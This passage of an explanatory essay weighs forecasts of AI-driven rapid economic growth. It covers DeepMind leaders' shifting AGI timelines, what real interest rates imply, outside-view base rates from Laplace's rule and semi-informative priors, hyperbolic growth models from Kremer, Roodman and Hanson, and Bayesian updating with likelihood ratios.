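Leaders of Google DeepMind have since moved their own dates closer. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years and said existing systems were nowhere near it. By October he expected it in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The latest date in his range moved from 2036 to 2029 in nine months. He has admitted using some urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously.

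Hassabis defines AGI strictly, as AI with all human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his proposed test of whether an AI trained only on pre-1911 knowledge could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field, agrees with the view Hassabis held in January and expects no AGI this decade.

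Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses a less demanding standard, "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people can do. He gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional scientists and composers, three to six years after minimal AGI. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Legg moved his timeline forward on 25 November 2026, five days after the Riemann proof.

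None of these dates comes with a growth rate. Hassabis could be right about 2028 and the economists right about 3.5%.

### What interest rates suggest

People lose nothing by answering a survey badly, whereas investors who misjudge the future lose money. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out what investors expect from AI. (Halperin later worked on the survey with Karger.)

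People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. With less saving and more borrowing, interest rates rise. The same would happen if people expected AI to kill everyone, because their savings would be useless. In the standard model, without uncertainty:

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, partly because they might not live to spend the money. *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, a lasting rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real rate by eight percentage points.

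Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries' inflation-protected bonds with surveys of expected growth and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. They concluded in January 2023 that rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 2.5% during 2025, up from slightly below zero at the end of 2021. About two thirds of that rise came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. A 2.5% yield is ordinary for an economy growing 2% a year.

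This rules out less than it might seem to. Suppose investors think consumption will grow 2% a year for ten years, and may then grow 10% a year for twenty. The table shows how much the possible boom would add to the yield of a bond that pays out once, after 30 years, if *γ* is 1.

| Chance of the boom | Added to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 14% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 1.7 points |
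| 100% | 5.3 points |

A modest chance of a boom has little effect on interest rates because investors value bonds mainly for the case in which the boom never comes and they need the money. Rates in 2025 were therefore hard to reconcile with investors being confident of a boom, but investors could easily have seen a one-in-seven chance of one. Rates also don't show whether investors agreed with the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth or their 3.5% forecast for rapid AI progress.

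In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about catastrophe. But prices respond only to surprises, so yields could also fall because investors had expected a good AI model to be slightly better. There were few major releases in those two years, and other news was moving bonds at the same time.

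The test also assumes that the people who set bond prices have thought about AI. Pension funds and central banks hold many long-term bonds for reasons unrelated to technology. An investor who is sure markets are wrong could bet on higher rates, but might have to wait years for others to agree, paying to keep the bet open. The profit would also be of little use, because by the time it arrived AI would have either made everyone rich or killed them.

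Another difficulty is that a boom might not make most people much richer. In the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, and median household income to be only 7% higher than they otherwise forecast. Households that expected this would have little reason to save less, and those that feared losing their jobs to AI would save more, which would push interest rates down.

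Government deficits, inflation and ageing populations move real interest rates as much as a moderate AI boom would. Borrowing to build data centres also raises rates, whether or not the data centres earn back their cost. Even a clear rise in rates would therefore not prove that investors expected faster growth.

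## How to weigh a rapid-change forecast against base rates

Surveys, bond prices and the heads of AI companies point to very different futures, so anyone who wants a single probability has to estimate it. A common method is to start with how often similar things have happened and then adjust for what is new. For a decade of 10% yearly growth in the United States, this gives a starting probability of about 4.5%. Evidence that is four times as likely if rapid change is coming as if it is not would raise that to 16%. Both figures depend on choices that reasonable people dispute.

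### The outside view and the inside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum. The members guessed it would take one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

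The team's guess was an inside view, which reasons from the details of the case. The colleague's answer was an outside view, which starts from the record of comparable cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Amodei's essay is mostly an inside view because he works out what powerful AI could do in a laboratory.

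A good forecast uses both the base rate and the details of the case. Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, recommends taking the outside view first. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner ask how likely it is that a particular American family has a pet. A good forecaster looks up the share of households with pets, about 62%, and only then considers what is known about this family.

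The outside view works best when there are many similar cases. *The outside view* reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, a figure the planner of a new railway can use directly. There is no comparable record of economies transformed by AI, so a forecaster has to choose which other cases to treat as similar.

### Defining the event

"Rapid change" is too vague a term for counting past cases. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a 30% rise in world output over its previous record, not over the year before, so a rebound from a disaster does not count.

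A less extreme event makes a better test here, namely US real GDP growth averaging at least 10% a year over a calendar decade.

This definition should also require output to start from its previous peak. Between 1933, the bottom of the Great Depression, and 1943, US real GDP grew about 2.7-fold, or 10% a year. Counting only calendar decades would exclude this case, since growth averaged about 3% a year in the 1930s and between 5% and 6% in the 1940s, but a forecaster who adopts rules just to remove awkward cases can get any answer. A better reason to exclude it is that output had fallen by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so much of the growth came from putting idle workers and factories back to work. From the 1929 peak to 1943, growth averaged only about 5% a year.

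The case still shows that a rich economy can expand very fast when it suddenly gets more workers and a customer for what they make. Output grew by about 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943, as the government bought weapons and millions of people took jobs. AI might supply the workers, but it is less clear who would buy what they make.

### Which past cases are comparable?

The closest match to the forecast event is the growth record of the richest countries since 1820. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year over that period (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Average annual growth in total output did not come close to 10% in any calendar decade. The data are fairly good, but they cover a period when machines could not do research.

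Japan's economy grew about 10% a year in the 1960s, and China's grew about as fast for three decades after 1980. These booms show that people can build factories, ports and cities quickly enough for 10% growth. But both countries could copy richer ones, and Japan's growth slowed once it had caught up.

AI is usually compared with steam, electricity and computers, none of which produced a decade of 10% annual growth in a leading economy. But three cases are too few to establish a base rate, and people would disagree about which inventions belong on a longer list.

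The only past changes as large as the boldest forecasts are the shifts to farming and to industry, each of which eventually made the world economy grow many times faster. Optimists prefer to compare AI to these shifts. A forecaster who uses them as the base rate because AI seems so powerful has already used the evidence of AI's power, and shouldn't count it again when adjusting the result.

### Laplace's rule

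An event that has never happened can still happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple way to estimate its probability. If an event has occurred *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula assumes that, before any trials, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. None of the 20 decades from 1821 to 2020 had such growth, so the formula gives the next decade a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%. The 2020s are more than half over without such growth, and counting them as another failure lowers the chance only slightly, to 4.3% for the 2030s.

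Laplace's rule is flawed because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long the trial is. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, points out in a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that the answer therefore changes with the length of a trial. Applied from 1956, when AI research began in earnest, the rule would have given a 97% chance of human-level AI within 30 years using yearly trials, but 50% using a single 30-year trial.

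Davidson solves this by choosing *p*, the chance of success in the first trial, to suit the length of the trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes this as a generalisation of Laplace's rule. In its simplest form, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). If someone in 1820 had given a decade of 10% growth a 1% chance, the twenty decades without one since then would lower that estimate only to 1/120, or about 0.8%.

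Davidson used the method for Open Philanthropy to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He counted time, researchers' work or computing power as trials, all of which had so far failed to produce AGI. His central estimate was about 8%, but other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

### Counting doublings instead of years

A year in 5000 BCE offered far fewer chances for a breakthrough than a year does now, because fewer people were alive to make one. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) suggests that the number of chances to discover a faster way of growing may be proportional to the size of the economy. If so, counting doublings of output makes more sense than counting years.

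Counting in doublings of world output instead of decades makes the estimated chance of another jump like those to farming and industry nearly 40 times as high. In Roodman's data, world output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is 15.5 doublings. Two jumps in about 1,200 decades give a 0.25% chance of another in the next decade. Two jumps in 15.5 doublings give a 17% chance of another during the next doubling. The last doubling took 19 years, so that is roughly 9% per decade.

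For the United States, counting doublings of output lowers the estimate. Output has doubled about ten times since 1820 without a decade of 10% growth, which implies a 1/12 chance of such a decade during the next doubling. At 2% growth a doubling now takes 35 years, so the chance per decade is about 2.5%.

| Past cases | How often it happened | Chance in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| United States since 1820, in decades | 0 in 20 | 4.5% |
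| The same, with a 1% chance for the first decade | 0 in 20 | 0.8% |
| United States since 1820, in doublings | 0 in 10 | 2.5% |
| Farming and industry, in decades | 2 in 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Farming and industry, in doublings | 2 in 15.5 | 9% |

The last two rows are for a different event, a lasting jump in world growth, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

### Has growth been accelerating for 10,000 years?

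Counting doublings is most persuasive if growth really does speed up as the world economy gets larger. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that it had done so for most of human history. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. A short equation describes this loop:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is the size of the population or of output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Kremer's estimates of *B* were close to 1. For any *B* above 0, *Y* reaches infinity on a particular date.

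In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In the 1990s the population was still ahead of their curve. The date has now passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. Population growth is below 1% a year because families in most countries have fewer children than before.

Roodman applied the equation to world output and added random shocks. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, though Roodman doesn't expect that to happen. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% by 2043. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries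 suggest, and that it could collapse as well as boom. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, output in one simulation soared and then fell to zero.

The 2047 date is sensitive to the choice of data. Changing which years are included moves it to between 2041 and 2060. When Roodman used another economist's historical estimates and stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2022. Since 1960, growth has also been slower than the model predicts. By a rough calculation, for output to reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, but average growth since 2000 was 3.7%. Starting the equation from the actual rate moves the date to the late 2060s.

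Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why growth stopped accelerating. Until about 1880, higher output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer, which broke this loop. AI workers could restore it, as in the growth models where AI does nearly all work. The long history of acceleration therefore supports today's forecasts only if AI can replace people in nearly all work.

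Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and would double every 6.3 years in a fully industrial economy. If the next jump were as large as earlier ones, output would double about every two weeks. This forecast extrapolates from very few jumps, and the model has already been wrong once. It placed the midpoint of the shift to industrial growth in 2020, on the way to nearly 12% a year, but world growth has stayed far below that.

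The data are also poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration. In Roodman's paper, the margin of error for world population is 75% in the year 1 and 25% even in 1700.

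Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he accepts much of the criticism of the data before 1500. If the population estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration over the following centuries could disappear. But he still prefers continuous acceleration, because growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and because a model with several separate jumps has more numbers to adjust. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mainly tested whether *B* is 1, even though any value above 0 leads to an explosion. He also accepted that growth may have accelerated in bursts, and that the bursts may all be over.

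This evidence fits both steady acceleration and one or two jumps, but both sides agree that growth rates have risen manyfold in the past. The long record is a good reason not to treat 2% or 3% growth as fixed, but a poor guide to when growth might speed up again.

### Adjusting the starting figure

The usual way to adjust a probability for new evidence is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 4.5% is odds of 1 to 21. The forecaster estimates how likely the evidence would be in a world heading for rapid change and in a world that isn't, divides the first estimate by the second, and multiplies the odds by this ratio. If the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 21, and the probability is 4/25, or 16%. The sceptic who started at 0.8% would reach only about 3%. Reaching even odds would require a ratio of 21 for the forecaster who started at 4.5% and 119 for the sceptic.

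The ratio is hard to estimate. Suppose that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 had an 80% chance in a world heading for rapid change, and a 40% chance in a world where AI masters mathematics but the economy changes slowly. The ratio would then be 2. The figures below are similarly rough judgements, meant to show how the method works.

| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of famous conjectures | 2 | AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still leave most work to people |
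| AI progress roughly doubled in pace at Anthropic | 1.5 | A feedback loop may be starting, but it does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself |
| Rising scores on AI benchmarks | 1.5 | Most forecasters expect better AI whether or not growth changes |
| Ordinary TFP growth so far | 0.8 | A boom could begin after years of ordinary growth |
| Forecasts by heads of AI companies | 1 | They have reasons to make them in either world |

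Multiplying these ratios gives 3.6, which would raise 4.5% to about 15%. But multiplying them is correct only if each item adds new information, and the first three all partly reflect the same improvement in AI models. A ratio of 4 for all the evidence together is therefore fairly generous.

The risk of counting the same evidence more than once is greatest with benchmarks. Suppose three tests each show rapid improvement, and a forecaster gives each a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 8, which raises the probability to 28%. If the three tests measure the same trend, the combined ratio should be close to 2, which raises it to only 9%. The forecaster should ask how surprising the second result is once the first is known. A model that can do longer tasks in METR's tests will usually also score higher on Epoch's index, so the index adds little beyond some reassurance that METR's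 tests aren't faulty.

The same mistake can favour sceptics. The starting figure of 4.5% already includes two centuries of steady growth, so that record can't also count as new evidence against rapid change.

### Splitting the forecast into two steps

Another check is to split the forecast into the chance that AI reaches some level by a given date and the chance of rapid growth if it does. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both happen. Rapid growth without such AI is unlikely enough to ignore. The table assumes AI that can do most mental and physical work by the end of 2030, followed by growth of 10% a year in the 2030s.

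| Chance of such AI by the end of 2030 | If the chance of growth is then 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| 80% | 4% | 16% | 40% |

A forecaster who accepts 16% has to hold estimates close to those in the middle of the bottom row. Someone who gives the AI only a 10% chance can't consistently accept 16%, because even if the AI were certain to bring the growth, the total would be only 10%.

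News about AI mostly affects the first step. If a forecaster already puts that step at 80%, even complete certainty would raise the final probability by only a quarter. Any large change after that would have to come from evidence about the economy. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed more about the economy than about the first step.

Multiplying the probability of rapid AI progress by the probability that it causes explosive growth makes sense only if both figures refer to the same AI, place and period. The economists' 14% chance of rapid AI progress and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth don't meet this condition. Their product, 7%, isn't the probability of any particular outcome, because the economists were considering AI in 2030 and the US economy, while Erdil and Besiroglu were considering world growth of 30% in any year before 2100.

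A forecast's conditions can also easily change when another paper reports it. In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation *and* explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report the figure as the chance of explosive growth *if* AI can broadly replace human labour. If the introduction is right, the figure already includes the chance of such AI, so multiplying by that chance would count it twice. For example, if the chance of such AI is 80%, a 50% chance of both implies a 62.5% chance of explosive growth once the AI exists.

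Taking both numbers from the same people is safer. The typical economist thought growth in the late 2040s would have a 10% chance of exceeding 7% a year if AI progressed rapidly. Multiplying this by the economists' 14% chance of rapid progress gives a 1.4% chance of both, so the chance of rapid progress followed by 10% growth in that period is at most 1.4%.

### Is AI too different for any comparison?

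Some optimists correctly point out that no earlier technology could do research or potentially take any job, and they conclude that no reference class fits AI.

But past forecasters could also point to real differences. Uranium releases over a million times as much energy per kilogram as coal, and biologists had never had a complete human genome before. Neither led to the rapid change people expected. If being new were enough to make the record irrelevant, it could never have counted against any of those forecasts.

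But farming and industry were also new, and they transformed growth. Hanson notes that accurate predictions of those jumps would have seemed fantastic beforehand. So the fact that AI is unprecedented doesn't settle whether it will transform growth too.

It is more useful to identify what stopped an earlier technology and give evidence that AI can overcome the same obstacle. Nuclear power cost too much to build, and doctors could not learn from genome data how to treat most diseases. Strong evidence would be an AI-run factory or drug laboratory that needs almost no people and costs less than its competitors. This would be much more likely in a world heading for rapid change than in one that isn't, so it should get a far higher likelihood ratio than another benchmark record.

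It also helps to say which cases an "outside view" refers to, because two centuries of steady growth give one outside view and Roodman's accelerating curve gives another. *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use both terms in several senses, and that Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, proposed in 2021 to stop using them.

Rejecting every comparison wouldn't make rapid change likely. Davidson argues that someone who doesn't understand what drives growth shouldn't rule out another large increase or confidently expect one. A forecaster who can't decide which cases to trust can average the results. The average of the sceptic's 0.8% and the 9% from counting world doublings is about 5%, close to the 4.5% from Laplace's rule.
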